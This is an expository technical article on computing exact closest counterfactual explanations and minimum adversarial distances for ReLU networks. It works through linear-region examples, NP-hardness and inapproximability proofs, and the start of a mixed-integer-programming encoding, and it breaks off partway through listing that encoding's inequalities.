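# Exact closest counterfactuals for ReLU networks, and why the distance to the decision boundary is hard to approximate

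## The closest input that changes a network's decision

When a bank's software rejects a loan application, one way to explain the decision without describing how the software works is to name a change to the application that would have led to approval. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the usual example of an applicant who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 but would have received it with £45,000. The altered application is a counterfactual, meaning an input that the classifier decides differently from the given one, offered as an explanation of the decision. There are usually many counterfactuals. An income of a million pounds would presumably also lead to approval, but it would tell the applicant very little, so the one of interest is the closest counterfactual, which differs least from the original application.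 The minimal distance is the distance between the two.

The closest counterfactual is the nearest input that changes the model's decision. For a simple scoring formula, finding it takes a line of algebra, but it is harder for neural networks. Networks built from ReLU units, one of the most common designs, compute functions made of finitely many flat pieces, so the closest counterfactual can be computed exactly. In the worst case, however, no fast algorithm can find it or even guarantee a close approximation. People who test whether small disturbances can flip a classifier's decision call the distance to this input the minimum adversarial distortion.

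### ReLU networks and their linear regions

A ReLU unit computes z, a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs max(0, z). A ReLU network stacks layers of these units and ends with one more weighted sum. With two classes, the final output is a single number f(x), and the decision here is approval if f(x) ≥ 0 and refusal if f(x) < 0. Many classifiers convert f(x) to a probability, which does not change the geometry. For example, Dissanayake and Dutta (2024), in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, approve at a probability of 0.5 or more, which corresponds to f(x) ≥ 0. With more classes, there is one output per class, the decision is the class with the largest output, and the difference between two outputs replaces f.

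A network with two inputs and two units is enough to show most of what can go wrong:

f(x1, x2) = 0.5 ReLU(x1 + 1) + 3 ReLU(x2 − 0.5) − 1.5

Here x1 represents income and x2 represents savings, both rescaled so that the applicant is at x0 = (0, 0). At x0, the first unit outputs 1 and the second outputs 0, so f(x0) = 0.5 − 1.5 = −1, which means the applicant is refused.

The activation pattern of an input lists which units are on (z above 0) and which are off. At x0 the pattern is on, off. For a fixed pattern, the network computes one linear function plus a constant, because a unit that is on passes z along unchanged, a unit that is off contributes nothing, and a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. This holds at any depth, and Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018) point out in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* that a single pass through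 the network is enough to get the coefficients.

All inputs that share a pattern form a linear region. Each unit contributes one linear inequality to its description, z > 0 or z ≤ 0, so the region is a polyhedron. A network with n units has at most 2ⁿ patterns, though Woods, Ryan and Alexander (2026), in *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks*, note that many combinations are infeasible in practice. (Some caution with the term is in order. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six non-equivalent definitions of "linear region" in common use. The one here is their "activation region". The choice affects how many regions a network has but not how far away its nearest counterfactual is.)

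The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the decision switches. Each region contains either no boundary or a flat piece of it, which is part of a hyperplane (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three). These pieces join at their edges to form the whole boundary.

### The formal problem

The closest input depends on which distance is used, and three are standard. The L1 distance adds up the absolute changes, the L2 distance is the straight-line length of the change, and the L-infinity distance is the largest single change. Changing one feature by 3 and another by 4 gives distances of 7, 5 and 4 respectively. Units also matter, since a pound and a year of employment are hardly comparable. Wachter and colleagues suggest an L1 distance that divides each feature's change by how much the feature typically varies in the data.

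For a refused applicant the problem is then:

minimise d(x, x0) subject to f(x) ≥ 0 and x in C

The set C contains the other constraints the answer must satisfy. Pal, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *DASH*, list the usual ones: ranges for each feature, features that cannot change, features that can move only one way (such as age), and categories that must take one of their real values. Without C, the search can return impossible inputs. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from earlier grades, an entrance exam score and race, coded 0 or 1, and then searched for the nearest student with an average prediction. One answer left the exam score at 39 and changed race from 0 to 0.3, and another set race to −0.4.

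Several inputs may be tied at the minimal distance. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with three yes/no features, where the class is 1 if the first two both hold or the third does. If only the first holds, switching on either the second or the third changes the class, so this input has two closest counterfactuals, each one change away.

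A closest input may not exist when the inequality is strict. If approval means f(x) ≥ 0, the set of approved inputs includes its boundary, so a refused applicant has a nearest approved point, provided C also includes its boundary. Refusal means f(x) < 0, which excludes points on the decision boundary. For an approved applicant, a refused point just beyond that boundary generally has another refused point slightly nearer. The distances approach a limit that no refused input attains, so a solver has no closest refused input to return.

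Croce and colleagues deal with this by counting a tie as a changed decision. The other remedy is to require the output to pass the threshold by some margin μ > 0, so that f(x) ≥ μ, or f(x) ≤ −μ in the other direction. Pal and colleagues include a margin in their formulation. A margin also guards against rounding, because a point exactly on the boundary may evaluate to −0.0000001 on a machine. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015), a fast search for adversarial images, had a similar problem. Its iterations often converged to the boundary without crossing it, so the the whole change to the image was lengthened by 2 per cent. With a margin, the reported distance is to the surface f = μ, which is usually only slightly further away than the boundary. The difference can be large if the output rises to exactly 0 at a nearby peak and then falls again, because the peak counts as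 a tie but doesn't meet a margin of any size.

Often only bounds on the minimal distance are known. The distance to any valid counterfactual is an upper bound, since the closest one can be no further away. Proving that no counterfactual exists within some radius makes that radius a lower bound. In *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) ask whether there is a counterfactual at distance at most k. If there is, k is an upper bound, and otherwise it is a lower bound. When the upper and lower bounds agree to within the solver's tolerance, the counterfactual that gave the upper bound is a certified optimum.

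### The same problem from two directions

Computer vision researchers studied this problem first. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) sought the smallest L2 change to an image that would make a classifier assign it a chosen wrong label, with every pixel kept between 0 and 1. The paper noted that the minimiser might not be unique and that exact computation is hard, and it used an approximation. To measure how fragile image classifiers are, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would make the classifier assign any different label.

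Wachter and colleagues came from law and philosophy, where a counterfactual statement concerns the "closest possible world" in which something is different. They recognised DeepFool's definition as "a counterfactual by a different name". They objected that the distances in use favoured tiny changes to many variables, when a person would want a large change to one or two, and that the results fell just outside the range of real images.

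*Semantics and explanation* (2020) holds that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent and differ in what the inputs mean to people. Freiesleben (2020) disagrees in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*. He argues that a perfectly accurate classifier would still have counterfactuals, since a 3 can be changed into a 9, but no adversarial examples, because an adversarial example has to be misclassified. He adds that an attack still works if the altered input is slightly further away than necessary, whereas an explanation can become misleading. If the nearest approved application differs only in salary, and the bank presents a slightly more distant one that also changes the applicant's gender, gender will look like a cause of the refusal.

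Freiesleben seems right about the concepts. For the computation, though, little hangs on it, because the true label appears nowhere in the minimisation. Given the same network, norm, constraints and margin, both communities are after the same number, and methods move between them: *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) draws on solver techniques first developed for adversarial examples. Their published distances are another matter. An L-infinity distance over free pixels and a weighted L1 distance over a loan form with age held fixed answer different questions. (Whether the closest point is plausible enough to serve as an explanation is a further question again.)

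### Distance to a flat boundary

Suppose for a moment that f is linear everywhere, f(x) = w·x + b, and that C imposes nothing. To reach the boundary from x0, a change δ must satisfy w·δ = −f(x0). Hölder's inequality says that |w·δ| is at most ‖w‖* ‖δ‖, where ‖w‖* is the dual norm of w, a second way of measuring length that goes with the chosen distance. So ‖δ‖ cannot be smaller than |f(x0)| / ‖w‖*, and since some δ always achieves equality,

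distance = |f(x0)| / ‖w‖*

The L2 norm is its own dual, and L1 and L-infinity are dual to each other. L1 distance is the sum of the changes to all the features, so the shortest move changes only the feature with the largest coefficient in absolute value, and the divisor is that absolute value. L-infinity distance is the largest change to any one feature, so the shortest move changes every feature by the same amount, and the divisor is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. Under L2, the shortest move changes the features in proportion to their coefficients, at right angles to the boundary. A margin μ adds μ / ‖w‖* to the distance, which is more where the slope is gentle.

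In a ReLU network, w is the gradient of f at x0, and the formula gives the distance to the hyperplane that the boundary would follow if x0's region extended forever. Because the region ends, Croce and colleagues also compute the distance from x0 to its nearest edge. If the hyperplane is at least as close as that edge, the formula gives the true minimal distance. If the edge is closer, the distance to the edge is only a lower bound, since the decision cannot change before that point. They found that regions in ordinarily trained networks were too small for this bound to be very informative. After training that deliberately enlarged the regions, the formula was exact for up to 99 per cent of test points, depending on the dataset.

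The formula can also fail when applied to each region separately, because it projects x0 onto a hyperplane and the projection may lie outside the region, where the network computes a different function. Adding the region's inequalities as constraints when minimising the distance fixes this, and the resulting problem is convex and easy to solve. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) formulates it for all three distances. Solving it for every region and keeping the nearest result gives the exact answer, but the amount of computation grows with the number of regions.

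### The example, region by region

The two-unit network has four regions, few enough to do by hand. The distances in the table are L2.

| First unit, second unit | Region | f on the region | Nearest boundary point | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on, off (contains x0) | x1 > −1, x2 ≤ 0.5 | 0.5 x1 − 1 | (2, 0) | 2 |
| on, on | x1 > −1, x2 > 0.5 | 0.5 x1 + 3 x2 − 2.5 | (0.135, 0.811) | 0.822 |
| off, on | x1 ≤ −1, x2 > 0.5 | 3 x2 − 3 | (−1, 1) | 1.414 |
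| off, off | x1 ≤ −1, x2 ≤ 0.5 | −1.5 | none | none |

In the applicant's own region the gradient is (0.5, 0), so the formula gives a distance of 1 / 0.5 = 2. The point (2, 0) lies in the region and f is 0 there, so it is a valid counterfactual, but it is not the closest. Any closer one must lie outside the region, which ends 0.5 away at x2 = 0.5, so far we know only that the minimal distance is between 0.5 and 2.

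Past that edge, the second unit becomes active and the output increases six times as steeply. The numerator in the distance calculation now uses the value this region's linear function would have at x0, −2.5, rather than the network's actual output there, −1. Using −1 would give a distance of 0.329, which is inside the radius already ruled out. The gradient (0.5, 3) has length √9.25 ≈ 3.041, so the distance is 2.5 / 3.041 ≈ 0.822, at the point (2.5 / 9.25) × (0.5, 3) ≈ (0.135, 0.811). Both coordinates satisfy the region's inequalities, so the projection is valid.

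When the first unit is off and the second is on, the hyperplane is x2 = 1. Projecting x0 onto it gives (0, 1), at distance 1, but this point is outside the region because the first unit is on there, and the network's output is 0.5 rather than 0. The nearest boundary point in the region is its corner, (−1, 1), at distance √2 ≈ 1.414. When both units are off, the output is always −1.5, so every applicant in that region is refused.

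The minimal L2 distance is therefore 0.822. Following the gradient at x0 gives a distance of 2, more than twice the true minimum, and suggests raising income, although the shortest change consists almost entirely of raising savings. The gradient with respect to savings is exactly zero at x0, so any fast search that starts by following the gradient can miss this change.

The minimum is in the same region under the other two distances. For L1 it is 2.5 / 3 ≈ 0.833, reached at (0, 0.833) by changing only savings. For L-infinity it is 2.5 / 3.5 ≈ 0.714, reached at (0.714, 0.714) by raising income and savings equally. In the other regions, the distance is at least 2 under L1 and at least 1 under L-infinity.

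## Why no fast method can guarantee a nearly minimal distance

Going through the linear regions one at a time worked for a network with two units and four regions. A network with 50 units could have 2⁵⁰ activation patterns, about 1.1 quadrillion, which is too many to solve a minimisation problem for each. A cleverer method might skip most of them, so the count alone doesn't prove that the problem is hard. But complexity theory shows that, under an assumption that most computer scientists accept, any method that always runs fast must fail on some networks, and on some of those it misses the minimal distance by an enormous factor.

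### Hard problems and approximation factors

A method is "fast" here if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem's description. For a network, that description includes every digit of every weight. P is the class of yes/no problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve. NP is the class of yes/no problems for which every yes answer has a short proof that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Most people in the field believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it. If they do differ, no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm.

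The standard NP-complete problem is 3-SAT, which asks whether a logical formula is satisfiable. The formula is made of clauses, and each clause joins three literals with "or". A literal is a variable or its negation. The formula is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. Another problem can be proved NP-hard by a reduction from 3-SAT, which is a fast way to turn any such formula into an instance of that problem whose answer shows whether the formula is satisfiable.

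An NP-hard problem may still be easy to approximate. An algorithm for the minimal distance has approximation factor α if, for every network and input, the distance it returns is at most α times the minimal distance. A factor of 1.1 would satisfy most users.

### Deciding whether a counterfactual lies within a given radius

In its yes/no version, the problem is to decide whether there is a counterfactual within distance r of x0. A yes answer is easy to check: given the counterfactual, a checker measures its distance from x0 and runs the network on it once. This puts the problem in NP, provided that the counterfactual does not take too many digits to write down. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) ensures this by assuming inputs of fixed precision, such as 32-bit numbers or the pixel values of an image.

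In 2017, Katz and colleagues showed that checking linear properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Marro and Lombardi proved that the special case of checking whether a counterfactual exists within radius r is also NP-complete for every Lp norm, including L1, L2 and L-infinity. Artelt and colleagues attribute the same result for counterfactual explanations to a 2020 paper by Barceló and colleagues. Artelt and colleagues also list models for which the problem is easy, including decision trees and single linear classifiers. For a single linear classifier, the formula for a flat boundary gives the answer.

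Marro and Lombardi's reduction turns a 3-SAT formula into a network with one input per variable. The starting point is (1/2, ..., 1/2) and the radius is 1/2 in L-infinity distance, so the search covers all inputs with coordinates between 0 and 1. The network treats a coordinate above 1/2 as true and any other as false. ReLU units can compute this step because the inputs have fixed precision. If μ is the smallest possible gap between two inputs, then (ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − μ)) / μ is 0 for x ≤ 0 and 1 for every larger x that can occur. Further units evaluate the clauses. The network's decision changes exactly when the input differs from the starting point and its true/false values satisfy the formula, so a counterfactual exists within the radius only if the formula is satisfiable.

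The same theorem implies that deciding whether no counterfactual lies within r is coNP-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems whose *no* answers have short proofs. A counterfactual proves an upper bound on the distance, and anyone can check it in one pass through the network, but some lower bounds may have no short proof unless NP equals coNP, which most computer scientists also doubt.

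In this network the radius hardly matters. If the formula is satisfiable, there is a counterfactual one rounding step from the start, because moving a coordinate from 1/2 to the next number up already makes it true. If the formula is unsatisfiable, there is no counterfactual at any distance. What is hard is finding out whether the network ever changes its decision. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, study this question for real-valued inputs without limits. Deciding whether the output is positive anywhere is NP-hard even with a single hidden layer, and so is approximating the network's largest output within any factor. (With few inputs and few layers, going through the regions is still feasible.)

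An algorithm that returns a counterfactual whenever one exists would therefore solve an NP-hard problem, even if its answer is far from the closest one. In practice, though, a counterfactual is usually already known. A bank, for example, has approved applicants on file, and any of them who meets the constraints in C is a counterfactual for a refused applicant. It is therefore more useful to ask whether a fast algorithm that starts from a known counterfactual can always find one whose distance is reasonably close to the minimum.

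### A network that encodes set cover

*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) answered this for L1 distance with a reduction from the set cover problem. An instance of set cover consists of n elements and d sets that together contain all of them. The task is to choose as few of the sets as possible while still including every element. Set cover is NP-complete, and unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee that the number of sets it chooses is within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n of the minimum, where ln is the natural logarithm and o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as n grows.

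Their network has one input per set. An input of 1 means the set is chosen and 0 means it is not, but the inputs are real numbers, so a search could also try values in between. Three kinds of gates keep these in-between values from helping.

Each input u_j first goes through a gate with thresholds at 1/d and 1 − 1/d:

t_j = −ReLU(1/d − u_j) + ReLU(u_j − 1 + 1/d)

The result t_j is negative when the input is below 1/d, exactly 0 when it is between the thresholds, and positive only when it is above 1 − 1/d. For each element i, a gate then computes v_i, the maximum of t_j over the sets that contain i. So v_i is positive only if at least one of those sets has an input above 1 − 1/d. The output F is the minimum of v_i over the elements, so it is positive only if every element has such a set. The decision changes when F > 0, and F = 0 counts as no change.

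Suppose there are three elements and three sets, A = {1, 2}, B = {2, 3} and C = {3}. The thresholds are 1/3 and 2/3. No single set contains all three elements, so the smallest cover has two sets, either A and B or A and C.

| Inputs for A, B, C | After the thresholds | Maxima for elements 1, 2, 3 | Output F | L1 distance from (0, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | −0.333, −0.333, −0.333 | −0.333, −0.333, −0.333 | −0.333 | 0 |
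| 1, 0, 0 | 0.333, −0.333, −0.333 | 0.333, 0.333, −0.333 | −0.333 | 1 |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 0.7, 0.7, 0 | 0.033, 0.033, −0.333 | 0.033, 0.033, 0.033 | 0.033 | 1.4 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.333, 0.333, −0.333 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.333 | 2 |

Setting A, B and C to 0.6 each gives an L1 distance of 1.8 but does not produce a counterfactual. A counterfactual must have A above 2/3, because no other set contains element 1, and B or C above 2/3 to cover element 3. Its L1 distance can therefore be arbitrarily close to 2 × (1 − 1/3) = 4/3 but never equal to it, since an input of exactly 2/3 gives a 0.

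The proof for the general case has two parts, completeness and soundness. Completeness means that a small cover gives a near counterfactual. Setting the inputs for the r sets of the cover to 1 and the rest to 0 gives F = 1/d at L1 distance r. Soundness means that a near counterfactual gives a small cover. If F > 0 at some point, the sets whose inputs exceed 1 − 1/d form a cover, and each adds more than 1 − 1/d to the distance. A point at distance at most αr(1 − 1/d) therefore has at most αr such sets, so if every cover has more than αr sets, there is no counterfactual within that distance. The smallest distance is thus the size of the smallest cover times (1 − 1/d), a factor that approaches 1 as d grows, and an algorithm that approximates one approximates the other.

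The flat part between the thresholds is unnecessary. For each element, the network can take the maximum of the raw inputs for the sets containing it, then take the minimum of these maxima and subtract 1/2. The output is at least 0 exactly when the sets with inputs of 1/2 or more form a cover, so the minimal L1 distance is half the size of the smallest cover, and some input attains it.

Unlike the network built from a 3-SAT formula, this one always has an obvious counterfactual, since choosing all the sets covers everything. Only finding a close one is hard, and how hard depends on the norm. Under L2, a cover of k sets is at distance √k(1 − 1/d) instead of k(1 − 1/d), so the same construction only rules out approximation within a factor of about the square root of ln n. Under L-infinity, raising all the inputs by the same amount moves no farther than raising one of them, so the problem is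 easy for this network.

### What the logarithmic factor amounts to

Weng and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the minimal L1 distance for networks with n neurons within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n. Somewhat more than polynomial time is not enough either under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the stronger assumption that 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. In that case, for some fixed c between 0 and 1, no algorithm that runs in time 2 to the power o(nᶜ) achieves the factor.

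Guaranteeing a lower bound close to the minimal distance is just as hard. Suppose a fast algorithm always returned a lower bound L that was at least 1/α of the minimal distance. Then αL would be an upper bound at most α times the minimal distance. Conversely, dividing an upper bound with this guarantee by α gives a lower bound that is at least 1/α of the minimal distance. αL is only a number, not a counterfactual, but the theorem already rules out computing such a number quickly. Weng and colleagues went on to build fast algorithms that compute valid lower bounds, with no guarantee of how close they are to the minimal distance.

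The constant in front of the logarithm needs some care because the proof uses n for the number of elements to cover, while the theorem uses it for the number of neurons. The maximum and minimum gates are not single ReLU units. Marro and Lombardi give the usual construction, max(x, y) = ReLU(x − y) + y, which takes one unit per pair, and larger gates chain these together. If I is the sum of the sizes of all the sets, the thresholds take 2d units, the maxima I − n and the final minimum n − 1, for a total of 2d + I − 1. The example has three elements and ten units. A strictly layered network needs even more units to carry values forward.

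Let N be the true number of units. Hard set-cover instances have polynomial size, so N is at most nᶜ for some constant c, and ln n is at least (ln N) / c. The barrier therefore remains logarithmic in the number of units, but the constant may drop from 1 to 1/c. It stays at 1 only if the hard instances have so few sets that N grows barely faster than n, which the appendix doesn't establish. If n denotes the number of units, the proof therefore supports a barrier of some constant times ln n, but not the specific constant 0.99 in the paper's abstract.

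Even at its strongest, this lower bound on the approximation factor is not very high, since the natural logarithm of 10,000 is only 9.2. For set cover itself, a simple greedy method that repeatedly adds the set with the most uncovered elements comes within a factor of about ln n of the smallest cover. The theorem is also asymptotic, so it gives no figure for a network of any particular size. If no stronger hardness result held, a fast algorithm with a logarithmic guarantee might still be worth looking for.

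### An exponential factor that is not about distance

Artelt and colleagues prove a theorem that looks much stronger. If P ≠ NP, then for any polynomial p, no polynomial-time algorithm achieves an approximation factor of 2^p(n) for counterfactuals of ReLU networks with n nodes, one hidden layer and binary inputs. They prove the same for averages of decision trees and for nearest-neighbour models. Because a factor of 2^p(n) is so loose, the theorem seems to rule out any approximation.

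The theorem is correct, but the quantity it concerns is not the distance. Wachter and colleagues had proposed searching for counterfactuals by minimising a sum,

loss(h(x), target) + λ × cost of the change

where h is the model's numerical prediction, the loss is the squared difference between that prediction and the desired one, and λ sets how much the cost counts. Artelt and colleagues prove that nobody can approximate this sum. An input may have a low cost and a poor prediction, and it is then a candidate like any other, with a large value of the objective.

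The proof gives the network one input for each logical variable and one for its negation. One hidden unit per clause outputs a large number M if none of the clause's literals is on, and 0 otherwise. Another unit per variable outputs M if the variable and its negation are both on. The prediction is the sum of these outputs, so it is 0 when the input describes a satisfying assignment and at least M when it does not. The search starts with all inputs at 0, the desired prediction is 0, and λ is 1.

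Suppose the formula has 50 variables, which gives 100 inputs, and the cost is the number of inputs changed. Suppose also that an algorithm guarantees an objective within a factor of 2²⁰ (about a million) of the minimum. The proof sets M to √(100 × 2²⁰) + 1 = 10,241. If the formula is satisfiable, some input has zero loss and costs at most 100, so the algorithm must return an input whose objective is at most 100 × 2²⁰ = 10,240². Any input with a wrong prediction has a squared loss of at least 10,241², which exceeds this bound. The algorithm must therefore return a satisfying assignment, which solves 3-SAT.

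The gap comes entirely from the loss. A counterfactual changes at least one of the 100 inputs and at most all of them, so any valid counterfactual is within a factor of 100 of the closest. The theorem therefore doesn't show that fast methods may return counterfactuals exponentially further away than necessary. Its proof does imply that finding any valid counterfactual is NP-hard in the constrained problem, where a counterfactual must have the right prediction. Froese and colleagues, and Marro and Lombardi, reach the same conclusion with different proofs.

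### An exponential gap in the distance itself

Artelt and colleagues make no claim about real-valued inputs, a case they call largely unexplored. The short argument below gives an exponential gap in distance for that case. It does not come from any of the papers named here, so a sceptical reader may want to check each line. It borrows one function, which Lee (2026) constructed for a different purpose in *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*.

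Take a 3-SAT formula with n variables and s clauses, and let z be a point with n real coordinates. The literal for variable i has the value z_i, and its negation has the value 1 − z_i. The deficit of a clause is ReLU(1 − the sum of its three literal values). When all the coordinates are 0 or 1, the deficit is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. Let P(z) be the L1 distance from z to the nearest point whose coordinates are all 0 or 1, and define

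S(z) = 1 − (sum of the clause deficits) − (3s + 1) P(z)

If the formula is satisfiable, S is 1 at a satisfying assignment, because every deficit is 0 there and so is P.

If the formula is unsatisfiable, S is never positive. To see this, let z′ be the 0/1 point nearest to z. At least one clause is false at z′, so the deficits there add up to at least 1. Between z′ and z, no literal value changes by more than P(z), so no deficit changes by more than 3P(z), and the sum of all s deficits changes by at most 3sP(z). At z the deficits therefore add up to at least 1 − 3sP(z), which gives

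S(z) ≤ 1 − (1 − 3sP(z)) − (3s + 1) P(z) = −P(z) ≤ 0

One detail needs repair before this works for all real inputs. Lee builds P by adding up z_i − ReLU(2z_i − 1) over the coordinates, which is the distance to the nearer of 0 and 1 only while z_i stays between them. Outside that range the expression is negative, and S could become positive far away even for an unsatisfiable formula. Feature ranges of 0 to 1 would prevent this. So would replacing the expression by

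ReLU(z_i) + ReLU(−z_i) − 2 ReLU(z_i − 1/2) + 2 ReLU(z_i − 1)

which equals the distance to the nearer of 0 and 1 for every real number.

Now add one more input, t, choose a large number M, and let the network compute

f(z, t) = max(S(z) − 1/2, t − M)

with approval when f ≥ 0, as in the loan example. The 1/2 is there because S can be exactly 0 for an unsatisfiable formula, at a 0/1 point where only one clause fails, and without it that tie would count as approval.

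The applicant is at z = (1/2, ..., 1/2) and t = 0. The three literal values in each clause add up to 3/2, so all the deficits are 0. P is n/2, so S = 1 − (3s + 1)n/2, which is −1 or less, and t − M is −M. Both are negative, so the applicant is refused.

Raising t to M always leads to approval, so a counterfactual at distance M is known in advance. If the formula is satisfiable, moving z to a satisfying assignment also works. This changes every coordinate of z by 1/2, so the L2 distance is √n/2. If the formula is unsatisfiable, S(z) − 1/2 is never above −1/2, so only raising t leads to approval, and the minimal distance is exactly M.

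A polynomial-time algorithm with any approximation factor below 2M/√n would decide 3-SAT, because it would return a distance below M exactly when the formula is satisfiable. M is a single constant in the network, and writing 2ᵏ takes only k + 1 binary digits, so M can be exponentially large while the network's description stays short. So if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor of 2^p(N) on the L2 distance, for any polynomial p in the number of units N. The conclusion also holds for L1 and L-infinity, where the distance for a satisfiable formula is at most n/2 and 1/2, respectively. It holds for guaranteed lower bounds too, by the conversion above, and for any required margin up to 1/2.

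The construction needs only one hidden layer. If f is instead S(z) − 1/2 + ReLU(t − M), the network has s + 4n + 1 units and the applicant is still refused at the start. When the formula is unsatisfiable, t must reach at least M + 1/2 for the applicant to be accepted.

Removing one clause from a formula can sharply reduce the minimal distance. With three variables, there are eight clauses that contain all three, one for each pattern of negations, and each true/false assignment makes exactly one of them false. The formula with all eight clauses is therefore unsatisfiable, and with M = 1,000 the closest counterfactual is 1,000 away. If we remove the clause that fails when all three variables are false, that assignment satisfies the formula and the minimal distance falls to about 0.853. This is slightly less than the distance to the assignment itself, √3/2 or about 0.866, because approval needs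 only S ≥ 1/2 and z can stop just short of the corner. Three variables have only eight assignments to check, but 300 have about 2 × 10⁹⁰, and a search that tried a great many without success would give no evidence that the minimal distance was below M.

### From the worst case to ordinary networks

The exponential gap comes from an exponentially large M, and it is fair to ask whether anything like that occurs in practice. A simple bound limits how bad things can get. Let K be the steepest slope of the network anywhere, in the chosen norm, and let D be the greatest distance from x0 to any point that the constraints allow. The output has to rise by |f(x0)| to reach the threshold, so the minimal distance is at least |f(x0)| / K. No counterfactual is further away than D. Any valid counterfactual at all is therefore within a factor of

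D × K / |f(x0)|

of the closest. In the two-unit loan example the steepest slope is 3.041 and the applicant's score is −1. If the permitted ranges of income and savings keep every alternative within a distance of 5, even the most careless choice of counterfactual is at most 15.2 times as far away as necessary.

The factor can be exponential only if a feature has an enormous range, the network is very steep, or the score is extremely close to the threshold. A network can be very steep without large weights, because slopes multiply from layer to layer. For example, if each layer has two units that both sum the previous layer's two units with weights of 1, the slope doubles at every layer. A large but not exponential factor requires none of these extremes. With M = n² in the 3-SAT construction, every constant in the network is at most polynomially large, yet no fast method can guarantee a distance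 within a factor of n of the minimum.

Deciding whether a counterfactual lies within a fixed radius is hard even when the weights are small, and adding random noise to them does not make it easy. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, tested the idea that hard networks depend on precisely aligned coefficients, which any real network would lack. In his model, an adversary picks the network, and then independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) is added to every weight and bias. The networks have one hidden layer, at most three inputs to each hidden unit, and coefficients between −1 and 1 before the noise is added.

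The network has four units per clause, arranged so that its largest output over inputs between 0 and 1 is one third of the greatest number of clauses that any assignment can make true. By a strong form of the hardness of 3-SAT, it is NP-hard to distinguish formulas in which all m clauses can be true together from formulas in which every assignment makes at least a tenth of them false. The largest output is 20m/60 in the first case and at most 18m/60 in the second, so the threshold is set between them, at 19m/60. At the centre of the box the output is −m/6, which is below the threshold, so finding an input with output above the threshold again means finding a counterfactual within L-infinity distance 1/2 of a given point.

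The noise also moves the output, and more clauses mean more coefficients to disturb, but the margin of m/60 on each side grows just as fast. At this noise level, the margin is large enough that the answer changes with probability at most e^(−m/8). An exact method that ran in polynomial time on average over the noise, for any network the adversary picked, would therefore give a fast randomised algorithm for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists consider that about as unlikely as P = NP. Soltanalian's theorem concerns the exact yes/no question and does not settle how well a fast method could approximate the distance after the noise.

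All of these networks were built to encode logical formulas. Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard, and Marro and Lombardi say they chose their networks without regard to how likely training is to produce them. A theorem about typical networks would need assumptions about the training data and the learning algorithm, and Marro and Lombardi note that such proofs are very difficult except in special cases. They still expect the worst case to matter somewhat in practice, because trained networks can represent functions as complicated as logical formulas. That seems plausible, but a network that can represent a hard formula may not have learned one. In their experiments on small image classifiers, fast searches overestimated the distance by only a few per cent on average.

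Difficulty also varies between inputs to the same network. Croce and colleagues observe that the general problem is NP-hard, but that the answer is immediate for any input where the flat-boundary formula is exact. Artelt and colleagues call for more analysis of average cases, and suggest settling for a good counterfactual instead of the closest one. The theorems exclude only a method that is fast and accurate on every network. For someone who needs the minimal distance, a slower method may still finish on the network at hand and prove that its answer is optimal.

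## Computing the exact distance with solvers

The usual slow method writes the whole problem, network included, as a mixed-integer program (MIP), an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here those are 0/1 variables recording which units are off and which are on. General-purpose solvers such as Gurobi and CPLEX, which companies also use for scheduling and logistics, can often rule out huge numbers of activation patterns without examining them one by one. The procedure runs as follows:

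1. Choose a box of inputs that must contain the answer.
2. Find a lower and an upper bound on z, the weighted sum entering each unit, over that box.
3. Replace every unit that cannot switch by 0 (always off) or by z (always on).
4. Give each remaining unit a 0/1 variable and four inequalities.
5. Add the constraints in C, the requirement f(x) ≥ μ, and the distance as the objective.
6. Run the solver until its upper and lower bounds on the distance meet.
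7. Put the returned input through the real network, check the decision, and measure the distance again.

### Encoding the network

The permitted feature ranges already form a box, but a known counterfactual usually gives a smaller one, because no point further away can be the closest counterfactual. In the two-unit loan example, the input (0, 1) has an output of 0.5, so it is a counterfactual at L2 distance 1. The search can ignore every point outside the box from −1 to 1 in both features, because all of those points are more than 1 away.

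Over this box, the first unit's z is x1 + 1, which lies between 0 and 2. It is never negative, so the unit always outputs x1 + 1 and needs no 0/1 variable. The second unit's z is x2 − 0.5, which lies between −1.5 and 0.5, so this unit can switch between outputting 0 and outputting x2 − 0.5.

For a unit that can switch, let l and u be the bounds on z, y the unit's output, and a the 0/1 variable. The four inequalities are:

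y ≥ 0
y ≥ z
y ≤ u·a
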